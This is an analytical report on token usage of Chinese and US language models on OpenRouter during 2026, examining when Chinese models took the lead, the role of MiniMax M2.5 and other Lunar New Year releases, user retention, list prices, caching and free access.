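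| Week in 2026 | Others (trillion tokens) | Chinese lead in the published sums (trillion tokens) | US share of Others needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 February | 6.89 | 1.18 | 59% |
| 9–15 March | 8.9 | 1.40 | 58% |
| 16–22 March | 9.5 | 3.82 | 70% |
| 30 March–5 April | 11.0 | 9.93 | 95% |
| 13–19 April | 11.3 | −0.47 | 48% |
| 5–11 October | 66.3 | 67.8 | over 100% |
| 16–22 November | 79.6 | 92.0 | over 100% |

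A result over 100% means that the Chinese lead was certain, whichever models were under Others. This happens when the leading Chinese models alone have more than half of the platform total, as they did on 5–11 October, with 86.74 of 172 trillion tokens. They had 53% on 16–22 November and 58% in the first week of December. This test works for any weekly report that gives a platform total. In February the Chinese top-nine sum was only about 30% of the platform total, so a Chinese lead was not yet certain.

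Codesota's analysis of 14 April gives some evidence of how Others divided. It is the closest available to a count of all models, because it uses OpenRouter's totals for whole developers, which include their smaller models. In the latest four weeks of Codesota's data, six Chinese developers together had 39.9 trillion tokens, while Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia together had 28.0 trillion. About 8.5 trillion belonged to developers too small for the chart, probably including Moonshot AI, which has no row of its own.

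Those four weeks probably began on 23 March and ended with an incomplete week, because the platform totals for that period add up to roughly Codesota's 76 trillion. For the three complete weeks, the top-nine sums come to 28.6 trillion Chinese and 10.1 trillion US tokens, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. Codesota's developer totals give only 1.4 to 1. China was clearly ahead by both measures, but the top-nine ratio is twice as high because it leaves out much of the US use, which was in models with too few tokens to make the top nine.

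Subtracting the top-nine sums from Codesota's totals shows that Others contained roughly 11 trillion Chinese tokens, 18 trillion US tokens and 8.5 trillion from developers that Codesota doesn't name. US models led Chinese models by about 18% of the tokens in Others. The extra day or two in Codesota's data barely affects this margin, because Chinese and US models had similar top-nine volumes in the week of 13–19 April.

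In the week of 9–15 February, US models needed a margin of 17%. If Others had the same makeup then as in the spring, the two countries were almost level in the week that National Business Daily reported the overtaking. But the makeup may well have been different in February, and a Chinese model, Pony Alpha, was anonymous for part of the week. The first week was therefore too close to call. OpenRouter's daily dataset could show which country led, since it names fifty models instead of nine.

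The evidence for a Chinese lead is much stronger in the following week, 16–22 February, when the lead was 2.46 trillion tokens. An 18% US margin within Others would have cancelled that lead only if Others had contained about 13.7 trillion tokens and the whole platform about 21.5 trillion. The platform processed less than 21.5 trillion tokens even a month later, in the week of 16–22 March. Chinese models therefore very probably overtook US models on OpenRouter in February, though perhaps a week later than the headline date.

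The week of 9–15 March was also close. The Chinese lead of 1.40 trillion was about 16% of Others, so an 18% US margin within Others would have put US models slightly ahead. But Hunter Alpha was still anonymous, and its tokens could have restored the Chinese lead. By the end of March, the lead was too large for either uncertainty to change which country was ahead.

### Two interruptions

National Business Daily's totals put Chinese models ahead in the two weeks from 9 to 22 February. If they had stayed ahead, 16–22 March would have been their sixth week in a row, but Lv called it the third. The new run therefore began on 2 March, and US models must have led in the week of 23 February–1 March. Coinlive's April report described the US lead of 13–19 April as the first in nearly two months, which is consistent with a US lead seven weeks earlier.

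The model figures from that time also make a US lead plausible. On 28 February, CGTN reported about 1.7 trillion tokens for MiniMax M2.5 in the latest week, down from 2.45 trillion. DeepSeek V3.2 had about 0.8 trillion, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 each had more than 0.6 trillion. The four models total at least 3.7 trillion, well below the previous week's 5.16 trillion.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had 0.997 trillion tokens. If the other four models in the top nine were from the US, they would have needed an average of about 0.68 trillion each to match the Chinese total, which is possible since third-placed DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.8 trillion. M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were all new, so some of the drop may have come from people who tried them once and stopped, but CGTN does not explain it.

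According to BestHub, the Chinese model M2.5 held first place for the five weeks before 16 March, including the week when US models had the larger combined total.

The interruption in April has a clearer cause. In the week of 30 March to 5 April, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus processed 6.24 trillion tokens, nearly half of the Chinese total. CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), on the site of a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives 4.6 trillion for the free version and 1.64 trillion for the preview. The model launched only on Thursday 2 April, and on Saturday 4 April it processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens, a one-day record for the platform.

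Two weeks later, neither version was in the top nine, and the end of free access is the most likely reason. Between those weeks the Chinese sum fell by 8.5 trillion tokens, and the loss of the two Qwen entries accounts for nearly three-quarters of the fall. A version that dropped below ninth place could still have had a few hundred billion tokens, counted under Others.

The US total rose 62% in the same two weeks, from 3.03 to 4.91 trillion tokens, but much of the increase came from counting more US models as Chinese ones dropped out of the top nine. The top six models in the earlier week were all Chinese, which left at most three places for US models. By 13–19 April, five places were free. If US models filled all the free places in both weeks, their average fell slightly, from 1.01 to 0.98 trillion tokens.

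US models led that week by only 0.47 trillion tokens in the top-nine sums. Their lead across all models was probably larger, because Others contained more US than Chinese tokens in the spring. For the same reason, US models may already have been ahead on 6–12 April, when the published sums showed Chinese models leading by 1.76 trillion. Others held between 10.7 and 17.1 trillion tokens, so an 18% US margin there would be at least 1.9 trillion, which is more than the published Chinese lead.

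Later reports imply that the current Chinese lead began on 27 April. TechNova (2026), in *知未：中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑*, an article on the Chinese portal Sina, called 22–28 June the ninth week of the lead. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) called 7–13 September the twentieth, and Yicai Global later called 16–22 November the thirtieth. Counting back from each gives the same start date. These outlets may all draw on the same tally, so their agreement isn't independent proof. But whoever keeps the count didn't treat 20–26 April as a Chinese win, so US models were probably ahead for a second week.

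Chinese models led in the published sums for two weeks in February, six weeks from 2 March to 12 April, and 32 weeks from 27 April to 6 December. That is 40 of the 43 weeks since they first overtook US models.

### February, March or April

The three runs explain most of the disagreement over when Chinese models overtook US models. Sinolytics, a consultancy that specializes in China, dates it to February 2026, which is correct for the first weekly lead. Yang dates it to the first two weeks of March, when the second run began. Yang also calls 30 March–5 April the fifth consecutive week, and someone who sees only that count would naturally assume that Chinese models first took the lead at the start of those five weeks. *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026), from the Chinese-language Canadian site 华侨网, says Chinese models have led since April, which is correct for the unbroken lead.

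Another reason for a March date is that the growth became much larger then. Asplund (2026) wrote in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open-source models had grown since March from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage to more than 50%. The published Chinese sum rose from about 28% of the platform total in mid-March to 48% at the start of April. But "a small fraction" understates the starting point, because a handful of Chinese models already had about 30% in mid-February.

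Chu cites the American broadcaster CNBC for a Chinese share of only 6–13% of OpenRouter use in February, which doesn't fit any of these dates. If 4.12 trillion tokens were 13% of the platform total, OpenRouter would have processed about 32 trillion tokens in the week of 9–15 February. Even in its busiest week of early spring, at the start of April, it processed 27 trillion. CNBC's range must describe something other than the share of all tokens in that week, perhaps an earlier period or a different measure of use.

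## Tracing the rise to the Lunar New Year releases

Lunar New Year fell on 17 February in 2026, and several Chinese companies released new models in the weeks before it. One of these models, MiniMax M2.5, accounted for most of the tokens that put Chinese models ahead on OpenRouter. M2.5 lost about two-fifths of its weekly volume before the end of February, but Chinese models kept their lead, and by late March others held first and second place.

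### The models and their claimed results

The four main releases are all mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialized sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory such a model needs. The number of active parameters, those it uses for a given token, largely determines how much computation it needs. Context is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once.

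| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Parameters, total / active (billion) | Context (tokens) | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January | 1,000 / 32 | 262,144 | Modified MIT |
| Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | By February | 196 / 11 | 128,000 in training | Open weights |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 11 February | 744 / 40 | 202,752 | MIT |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | 12 February | 230 / 10 | 196,608 | Open weights |

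The sizes come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, the technical reports *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) and *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026), and SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*. SemiAnalysis found a release date of 13 February in M2.5's license file, a day later than the date on OpenRouter. Alibaba also released Qwen 3.5 around the holiday, but no Qwen model was in OpenRouter's top ten on 22 February.

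In the developers' own test results, these models came close to the best American ones. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, MiniMax reported 80.2% for M2.5, while Gülen gave 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5 scored 77.8%, according to *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model*. StepFun claimed 51.0% for Step 3.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. It also claimed 69.0% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research on which M2.5 scored 76.3%. Moonshot AI promoted K2.5 for visual coding and for splitting a task among agents working in parallel.

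The testing company Vals AI gave M2.5 a lower SWE-bench score of 74.2%, according to OpenRouter's *MiniMax: MiniMax M2.5*. The choice of agent program explains some of the difference. MiniMax got its headline score with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but only 76.1% with another agent, OpenCode. M2.5's American rival, Claude Opus 4.6, scored slightly lower with OpenCode in the same tests, at 75.9%.

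SWE-rebench is a harder check because it keeps collecting new bugs, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. In the January 2026 results that the GLM-5 Team reprinted, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 52.9% of tasks, GPT-5.2 51.7%, GLM-5 42.1% and Kimi K2.5 37.9%. GLM-5's lead over its predecessor, GLM-4.7, which solved 41.3%, was smaller than the margin of error. In the same report, the team claims an average improvement of about 20% over GLM-4.7 on eight other benchmarks.

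In Z.ai's in-house tests, GLM-5 also had trouble finishing whole projects. When it built websites with React, a common programming toolkit, it met 71.0% of the individual requirements, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 70.7%. But it met every requirement in only 34.6% of projects, compared with 39.7% for Opus.

K2.5 led other open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*. GLM-5 then became the first open-weight model to score 50 on that index.

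Z.ai ran GLM-5 anonymously on OpenRouter under the name Pony Alpha and presented this as a test free of prejudice against Chinese models. In the GLM-5 Team's preliminary count, 25% of users guessed Claude Sonnet 5, 20% guessed DeepSeek, 10% guessed Grok, and the remaining 45% correctly guessed GLM-5. Many users thought it might be a leading US model, which is a good sign of its quality, but the test was only partly blind because nearly half of all users recognized it.

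The independent scores suggest that these models were good enough for much coding work, though still behind the best US models. They were also much cheaper, and coding agents use many tokens. In MiniMax's tests, M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per SWE-bench Verified task, equivalent to 550 average OpenRouter requests in late 2025. At that rate, about 409,000 bug-fixing tasks would use 1.44 trillion tokens, the volume National Business Daily attributed to M2.5 in its first days.

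### Why Chinese companies release before the holiday

The Lunar New Year holiday is an effective deadline for model releases. Chinese offices close for more than a week, so a team that misses the deadline may have to wait until late February, after its rivals' models have had the public's attention. DeepSeek's success in 2025 probably made releasing before the holiday more attractive. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, nine days before that year's Lunar New Year, and R1 was worldwide news by the time the holiday began.

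MiniMax and Z.ai also had new shareholders to impress. MiniMax released M2.5 barely a month after its stock market listing in Hong Kong (mlabonne, 2026), and Z.ai had recently listed too.

Holiday use in China can't explain much of the rise on OpenRouter, because mainland China accounted for only a small share of its traffic. Most of the platform's customers were working as usual in mid-February, when several cheap new coding models came out at about the same time.

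### How much of the February rise came from M2.5

National Business Daily reported that OpenRouter processed 3.21 trillion more tokens during 9–15 February than in the week before, and attributed 1.44 trillion of the increase to M2.5. Chinese models' total rose by 1.85 trillion tokens, from 2.27 to 4.12 trillion. M2.5 therefore accounted for about 78% of that gain.

That is a large volume for a model available for at most four days of the week. It works out at 0.36 trillion tokens a day, or 18% of the platform's daily average. OpenRouter's leaderboard of 22 February shows that M2.5 kept up this pace, with 2.83 trillion tokens in seven days, or 0.40 trillion a day.

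The growth rate on the same leaderboard seems to contradict the newspaper's figure of 1.44 trillion tokens. M2.5 was up 197% from the previous seven days, which implies that it had only 2.83 ÷ 2.97, or 0.95 trillion tokens, in its first days. The periods probably differ by a day. If the leaderboard covered 15–21 February, the previous seven days ended on Saturday 14 February, while the newspaper's week also included Sunday. M2.5 would have needed about 0.49 trillion tokens on that Sunday to reach 1.44 trillion, which is somewhat more than its average for the next few days but quite possible.

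Later figures are also consistent. KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage*, published on 26 February, put M2.5's total for the month so far at 4.55 trillion tokens. Subtracting 1.44 trillion leaves 3.11 trillion for roughly ten days, or 0.31 trillion a day. On 25 February, OpenRouter's leaderboard showed 2.09 trillion tokens over seven days, or 0.30 trillion a day.

The growth rates also give estimates of the other Chinese models' volumes for 9–15 February. For example, K2.5 had 1.1 trillion tokens on the 22 February leaderboard, down 20%, so it had about 1.4 trillion (1.1 ÷ 0.8) in the previous seven days. The GLM-5 estimate includes an extra day at its later average.

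| Model | Estimated tokens, 9–15 February (trillion) |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.44 (as published) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.7 |
| GLM-5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.0 |

The estimates are rough, but their total is close to the published 4.12 trillion. Gülen gives the same growth rates with different token totals, including 2.45 trillion for M2.5, so OpenRouter may have updated the rates and totals at different times.

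M2.5 and GLM-5, both new that week, together had about 1.9 trillion tokens, slightly more than the whole Chinese gain. The other Chinese models in the top nine therefore added nothing to the gain on net. K2.5 had probably grown, since Mordi reported in Aigazine that it led a weekly ranking from before M2.5 appeared, with about 0.86 trillion tokens. Declines in other Chinese models, or the loss of Chinese models that dropped out of the top nine, must have offset any such growth.

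Excluding M2.5, the Chinese total for 9–15 February was 2.68 trillion tokens, below the US total of 2.94 trillion. For the following week, subtracting the 2.45 trillion that Gülen reported for M2.5 leaves 2.71 trillion for the other Chinese models, almost equal to the US total of 2.70 trillion. These subtractions overstate how much the lead depended on M2.5, because some of its users would otherwise have chosen another Chinese model. K2.5's volume fell by about a fifth while M2.5's nearly tripled, which suggests that some customers switched from K2.5 to M2.5.

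Over the three weeks to 22 February, the Chinese total rose by 2.89 trillion tokens, and M2.5's 2.45 trillion equals 85% of that rise. National Business Daily published these figures, but they are hard to reconcile with its statement that no single product drove the growth. The statement fairly describes the rankings, where four of the top five models were Chinese. It also became more accurate in March, when the Chinese total grew again while M2.5's usage fell.

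MiniMax's usage also grew outside OpenRouter. The company said that average daily token use across its whole M2 series was more than six times as high in February as in December, according to GMT8 Press' *MINIMAX*. That figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from M2.5.

### The models that took over in March

In the week of 16–22 March, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro ranked first and Step 3.5 Flash second, according to Lv. M2.5 had dropped to third, ahead of DeepSeek V3.2, and GLM-5 Turbo, a newer Z.ai model, was sixth. K2.5 and the original GLM-5 were no longer in the top nine, a month after ranking second and third.

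The next table shows seven-day token usage, in trillions, for the main Chinese models from February to April. The data come from OpenRouter's leaderboards of 22 February and 27 March, CGTN's report of 28 February, and Coinlive's figures for 13–19 April.

| Model | 22 February | 28 February | 27 March | 13–19 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.83 | about 1.7 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | not released | not released | 1.08 | 0.96 |
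| Kimi K2.5 | 1.10 | over 0.6 | outside top five | outside top nine |
| GLM-5 | 0.95 | over 0.6 | outside top five | outside top nine |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | not released | not released | 3.28 | 1.15 |
| Step 3.5 Flash (free) | outside top ten | outside top five | 1.53 | outside top nine |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.28 |

MiMo-V2-Pro had the clearest launch spike. Xiaomi released it under its own name on 18 March, after offering it for a week as Hunter Alpha. By 27 March its seven-day volume was up 1,339%, but the previous seven days probably included only two under the new name. Three weeks later its volume had fallen by 65%. M2.7, also released on 18 March, was up 1,968% for the same reason, but it kept most of its volume into April.

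Step 3.5 Flash, by contrast, rose late. StepFun's February technical report already describes the model's first week on OpenRouter, when it ran at about 170 tokens per second. Yet on 22 February it was still outside the top ten, so it had less than 0.44 trillion tokens. Its volume more than tripled over the next month. Free access may explain this rise, because the entry that reached second place was the free variant. The rise came too late to be explained by curiosity about a new model.

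DeepSeek V3.2 is the table's best example of lasting use. It predated the Lunar New Year releases and never ranked first in these weeks, but its volume grew by 73% from 22 February to mid-April. By then it was the most-used Chinese model, because it had kept growing while the newer ones declined.

### How to measure lasting use

Token totals don't measure whether the same people keep using a model. OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token study examined this with cohort retention. A cohort is the group of users who first try a model in a given month, and its retention rate is the share of them who use the model in a later month. If 1,000 people first use a model in February and 400 of them use it in July, the cohort's retention at month five is 40%. A user who skips March and returns in April counts as active in April, so the rate can rise as well as fall.

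Most cohorts in the study shrank quickly, but about 40% of people who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active at month five. For GPT-4o Mini, only the July 2024 launch cohort lasted well. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had no lasting cohort.

Aubakirova and colleagues call this pattern the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. In their account, each new model attracts people with a task that earlier models couldn't handle. If the model is the first to do it well enough at an acceptable price, those users build their software around it and have little reason to leave. That leaves fewer unsolved tasks that could bring later models such loyal users.

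The retention figures fit this account but don't prove it. Without the text of requests, the researchers couldn't check whether loyal users had a problem that only one model could solve. People who try a model in its first month may also be more committed developers than those who come later, which would raise retention even if the model had no special advantage. The study also describes strong lock-in for early users but attributes the rapid rise of new open-weight models to "low switching friction". Both can be true if they apply to different customers, but the study doesn't report how many belong to each group.

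Unusually, some DeepSeek users left and then came back. Some who first tried R1 in April 2025, for example, returned around month three. Aubakirova and colleagues call this a boomerang effect and suggest that these users had compared other models and found DeepSeek the better fit. A fall in use after launch is therefore weaker evidence that such a model has lost its customers for good.

The study ended before M2.5 and GLM-5 were released in February, so its retention rates don't show whether users stayed with those models. Their token totals are only a partial substitute, since a model that keeps 40% of its users can still maintain its total if each remaining user uses two and a half times as many tokens.

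### M2.5, K2.5 and GLM-5 after February

M2.5's weekly volume fell from 2.83 trillion tokens to about 1.7 trillion between 22 and 28 February, shortly after a free week at the coding tool Kilo ended. It then fell more slowly, to 1.05 trillion in late March, and was still at that level in mid-April. So M2.5 kept 37% of its February peak for at least two months after launch, more than curiosity alone would explain. By mid-May it had fallen to 26th place, according to OpenRouter's *MiniMax M2.5*.

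MiniMax as a company held on to its February gains for longer. M2.5 and M2.7 together had 2.13 trillion tokens on the late March leaderboard and 2.01 trillion in mid-April, about the same as M2.5 alone had on 25 February. Customers may have moved from the older model to the newer one, although the totals would be the same if MiniMax had lost some customers and gained others.

GLM-5's usage declined further. OpenRouter's *Z.ai: GLM 5* showed about 21 billion tokens a day at the start of May, or 0.15 trillion a week. By late May, OpenRouter reported 0.124 trillion a week, 13% of GLM-5's volume on 22 February. Nearly all of the remaining traffic was input, with 20.8 billion prompt tokens and less than a billion output tokens on the day in early May. This is typical of agents, so some customers had probably kept GLM-5 in working software.

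K2.5 is harder to follow because it left the top of the rankings by March. In September, the five public apps that used it most had sent it a combined 68 billion tokens, according to OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI: Kimi K2.5*. If that list covers a month, as OpenRouter's app lists for single models did in May, that total is less than 2% of the 4.02 trillion tokens that KrASIA reported for K2.5 in February. This comparison exaggerates the fall because the list omits private customers and smaller apps. Almost 30% of the 68 billion tokens came from two services for role-playing with fictional characters, although Moonshot AI had promoted the model for coding.

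None of the three models was in OpenRouter's top ten in mid-September. The list included Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash, with 11.4 trillion tokens a week, twelve times GLM-5's volume on 22 February, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, with 7.96 trillion. MiniMax and Moonshot AI had no models on it. By early November both were back with new releases, MiniMax M3.1 Flash (4.66 trillion tokens) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (4.39 trillion), and StepFun's Step 5 Preview had 7.15 trillion, according to OpenRouter.

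This turnover fits a pattern the investor Tunguz found in OpenRouter's weekly data. Use of open-weight models jumps when several new ones come out, then settles at a higher level, while the leading model keeps changing. The 100-trillion-token study had reported the same pattern for 2025 and described it as a sign of "genuine production use". The Chinese totals followed this pattern in spring 2026. Even in the week of 13–19 April, when US models were ahead again, the leading Chinese models totaled 4.44 trillion tokens, nearly twice their 2.27 trillion before M2.5 and GLM-5 came out.

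## Converting tokens into money: prices and free access

MiniMax M2.5 accounted for most of the Chinese gain in February 2026. At list prices, a million tokens cost about 18 times as much on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as on M2.5. Chinese models could therefore lead in tokens while US models brought in more money, though how much more depends heavily on which US models customers used.

### List prices in February

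Providers charge separately for input and output, and most give a large discount on input that they read from a cache. National Business Daily reported prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens for M2.5, and $5 and $25 for Opus 4.6. It reported the same input price for GLM-5 as for M2.5.

The Opus prices match those in *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. M2.5's usual output price was $1.20, slightly higher than the newspaper's figure. MiniMax's announcement gives prices of $0.30 for input and $2.40 for output for a faster version, M2.5-Lightning, and half that for the standard one, which VentureBeat took to mean $0.15 and $1.20. But LiteLLM, a program that tracks API costs, uses $0.30 and $1.20 for the standard model on MiniMax's own service, and most hosts on OpenRouter charged the same in October, so the "half" apparently applied only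 to output.

The newspaper's $0.30 price for GLM-5 is too low to be a list price. Z.ai charged $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Other hosts charged less, but OpenRouter still showed $0.72 and $2.30 in late March. The $0.30 figure is closer to what customers pay after cache discounts, so it is a poor comparison for M2.5's undiscounted price.

The table assumes nine input tokens for each output token, so a million tokens cost 0.9 times the input price plus 0.1 times the output price. The prices for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from JadeGate, a model directory. The GPT-5 mini price is for Microsoft's Azure cloud and comes from the software vendor Maxim's comparison of the model with MiniMax M2.5. Google launched Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens.

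| Model | Country | Input ($ per million) | Output ($ per million) | Cost of a million mixed tokens ($) | Multiple of M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | China | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5 | China | 1.00 | 3.20 | 1.22 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | US | 0.28 | 2.20 | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 1.25 | 10.00 | 2.13 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 1.75 | 14.00 | 2.98 | 7.6 |
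| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 3.00 | 15.00 | 4.20 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 5.00 | 25.00 | 7.00 | 17.9 |

At National Business Daily's output price of $1.10, M2.5 would cost $0.38 and Opus 18.4 times as much, so the newspaper's error hardly affects the comparison. The choice of US model affects it far more, since GPT-5 mini cost only a fifth more than M2.5, and GLM-5 cost more than Gemini 3 Flash.

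### From a token lead to a spending gap

If all tokens from Chinese models in the week of 9–15 February had been priced at M2.5's rate, and all tokens from US models at Opus 4.6's, customers would have spent $1.6 million on 4.12 trillion Chinese-model tokens and $20.6 million on 2.94 trillion US-model tokens. Spending on US models would have been 13 times as high, even though customers used 1.4 times as many tokens from Chinese models.

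That is a rather unrealistic upper limit, because most US tokens must have cost far less than $7 per million. The revenue estimate for OpenRouter in March implies that customers spent about $17 million a week on the whole platform, or roughly $0.85 per million tokens. OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token study found a similar price in 2025, with a median of $0.73 per million across categories of use, after cache discounts.

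At the other extreme, if all the US tokens had gone through Gemini 3 Flash, the most-used US model on the late-February leaderboards, they would have cost $2.2 million, still 1.4 times the Chinese total at M2.5's price. The following week, the Chinese lead in tokens grew to 1.91 to 1, and under the same assumptions each country's tokens would have cost $2.0 million.

Users would have clearly spent more on Chinese models than on US models only if Chinese tokens were much more expensive than M2.5's. At GLM-5's list price, the first week's Chinese tokens would have cost $5.0 million, but GLM-5 had only about an eighth of those tokens. Even at that price, spending on US models would have been equal if Opus 4.6 had 15% of US tokens and Gemini 3 Flash had the rest. US models therefore probably earned more in the first week, but well under 13 times as much.

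### Real requests and cached input

A ratio of nine input tokens to one output token understates the share of input. On one day for which OpenRouter published figures, Opus 4.6 processed 22.1 billion prompt tokens and 335 million completion tokens, a ratio of 66 to 1. In OpenRouter's figures for GLM-5 in May, the ratio was 47 to 1. A ratio of 50 to 1 is closer to actual use of these two models.

Caching lowers the cost further, especially for agents, which resend much of the same text with every call. Anthropic charges $0.50 per million cached tokens on Opus 4.6, a tenth of the normal price, and Z.ai charges $0.20 on GLM-5. The hosts of M2.5 charged $0.03 to $0.06 in October.

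Cached input is now the norm for some models. In December, GLM-5's five hosts on OpenRouter read between 39% and 89% of input from the cache, with a token-weighted average of about 74%. The busiest host had the highest list price, $1.00, but 89% of its input came from the cache, so its customers paid an average of $0.287. That was almost the same as at a host with a 40% discount and less caching.

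The next table shows the cost per million tokens with different mixes. The cached cases use $0.03 for M2.5.

| Input to output | Share of input from the cache | M2.5 ($) | GLM-5 ($) | Opus 4.6 ($) | Opus as a multiple of M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | none | 0.39 | 1.22 | 7.00 | 18 |
| 50 to 1 | none | 0.32 | 1.04 | 5.39 | 17 |
| 9 to 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.64 | 3.76 | 19 |
| 50 to 1 | 80% | 0.11 | 0.42 | 1.86 | 18 |

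In the last row, for example, 51 million tokens on Opus 4.6 include 10 million at the full input price ($50), 40 million from the cache ($20) and 1 million output tokens ($25). The total is $95, or $1.86 per million tokens. Realistic use can cut the bill by almost three-quarters on either model, but the ratio between the two models' bills stays at 17 to 19.

Opus costs only six times as much as M2.5 if 80% of input is cached on Opus and none on M2.5. The table also leaves out Anthropic's charge for storing text in the cache and its higher prices for prompts above 200,000 tokens. Both raise the cost of Opus.

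M2.5's saving over Opus 4.6 is smaller per finished task than per token. MiniMax reported that M2.5 cost 10% as much as Opus per task on SWE-bench Verified. If its tokens cost an eighteenth as much, and caching and the proportion of output were similar, Opus used about 55% as many tokens, or roughly 2 million per task compared with M2.5's 3.52 million. At that ratio, M2.5's 1.44 trillion tokens in its first days were equivalent to about 0.8 trillion Opus tokens for the same amount of bug-fixing.

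VentureBeat also quoted a podcast host who estimated that a task costs $0.15 on M2.5 and $3.00 on Opus. At list prices, $0.15 buys only 0.38 million tokens on M2.5, about a ninth of what MiniMax's test used, so the estimate must be for shorter tasks or for almost completely cached input.

### Why the Chinese models were cheap

M2.5's design keeps its running costs low. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token as follows:

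1. The model turns the token into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers.
2. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called a router scores the layer's experts, the sub-networks that could process the token.
3. The router picks the few experts with the highest scores. Only those experts do any calculation.
4. The layer combines their results, giving more weight to the higher-scoring experts, and passes the sum to the next layer.

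A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. M2.5 uses 10 billion of its 230 billion parameters per token, so it needs about 20 billion operations. If it used all of them, it would need about 460 billion. GLM-5 has four times as many active parameters as M2.5, and its list prices are about three times as high.

The host must still keep all 230 billion parameters in memory, since any expert may be needed for the next token. The model therefore costs less per token to run when it has many customers, because one set of machines can process their tokens together.

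This design alone can't explain the price gap with US models. Google has described its Gemini models as mixture-of-experts too. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Opus 4.6, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its price covers computing.

Competition among hosts is a second explanation, and the evidence for it is good. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies running models for OpenRouter customers rose from 27 in early 2025 to 90 by the end of the year, and that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark results. Because M2.5's weights are open, a host that charges too much loses customers to another host of the same model. Anthropic doesn't face this competition because it controls access to Claude.

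The prices hosts charged for MiniMax's M2.5 in October probably covered the cost of running it, although critics often suspect that low Chinese prices reflect subsidies or deliberate losses. Nearly every host charged about $0.30 and $1.20, and independent hosts have little reason to lose money to make MiniMax popular. State support such as cheap electricity could reduce costs at data centers in China, but the hosts included DigitalOcean, an American cloud company. MiniMax may still not have covered its own costs, which include training, and hosts' costs may have been higher in February.

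The evidence of introductory pricing is clearer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked OpenRouter prices from February 2024 to October 2026 and found that two heavily used models, China's DeepSeek V4 Flash and the US's Gemini 2.5 Flash, became more expensive once customers had adopted them. These increases show that developers in both countries used temporary low prices to attract customers, though those prices weren't necessarily below cost.

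Z.ai raised prices much sooner. On 12 February, the day after it released GLM-5, it increased the price of its coding subscriptions by at least 30% for new customers, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (2026). The company cited rapid growth in users. The increase is hard to reconcile with a plan to win market share regardless of losses, although it suggests that the old price was too low for the computing capacity Z.ai had.

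### Free access

The price is certainly below the cost of running the model only when the variant is free. In February and March, the top-ranked models included free variants of the American Trinity Large Preview and China's Step 3.5 Flash. The anonymous test models Pony Alpha and Hunter Alpha were also free. By April, LLM Reference's *MiniMax M2.5 on OpenRouter* listed a free variant of M2.5 beside the paid one.

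Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus is the best example of usage falling after an offer ends. Its two versions totaled 6.24 trillion tokens in the first week of April, but two weeks later neither was in the top nine. Step 3.5 Flash also left the top nine by mid-April, but newer models had arrived by then, and the date its free access changed is unclear. M2.5's usage dropped in late February, around the end of a free week at the coding tool Kilo. Kilo was only one source of its traffic, so some of the loss was probably ordinary decline after a launch.

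The Kilo offer matters most to the original claim because the Chinese lead in the week of 9–15 February depended on M2.5. Free use would have had to be 82% of M2.5's volume that week (1.18 of 1.44 trillion tokens) to account for the whole lead, which seems too much for a single coding tool.

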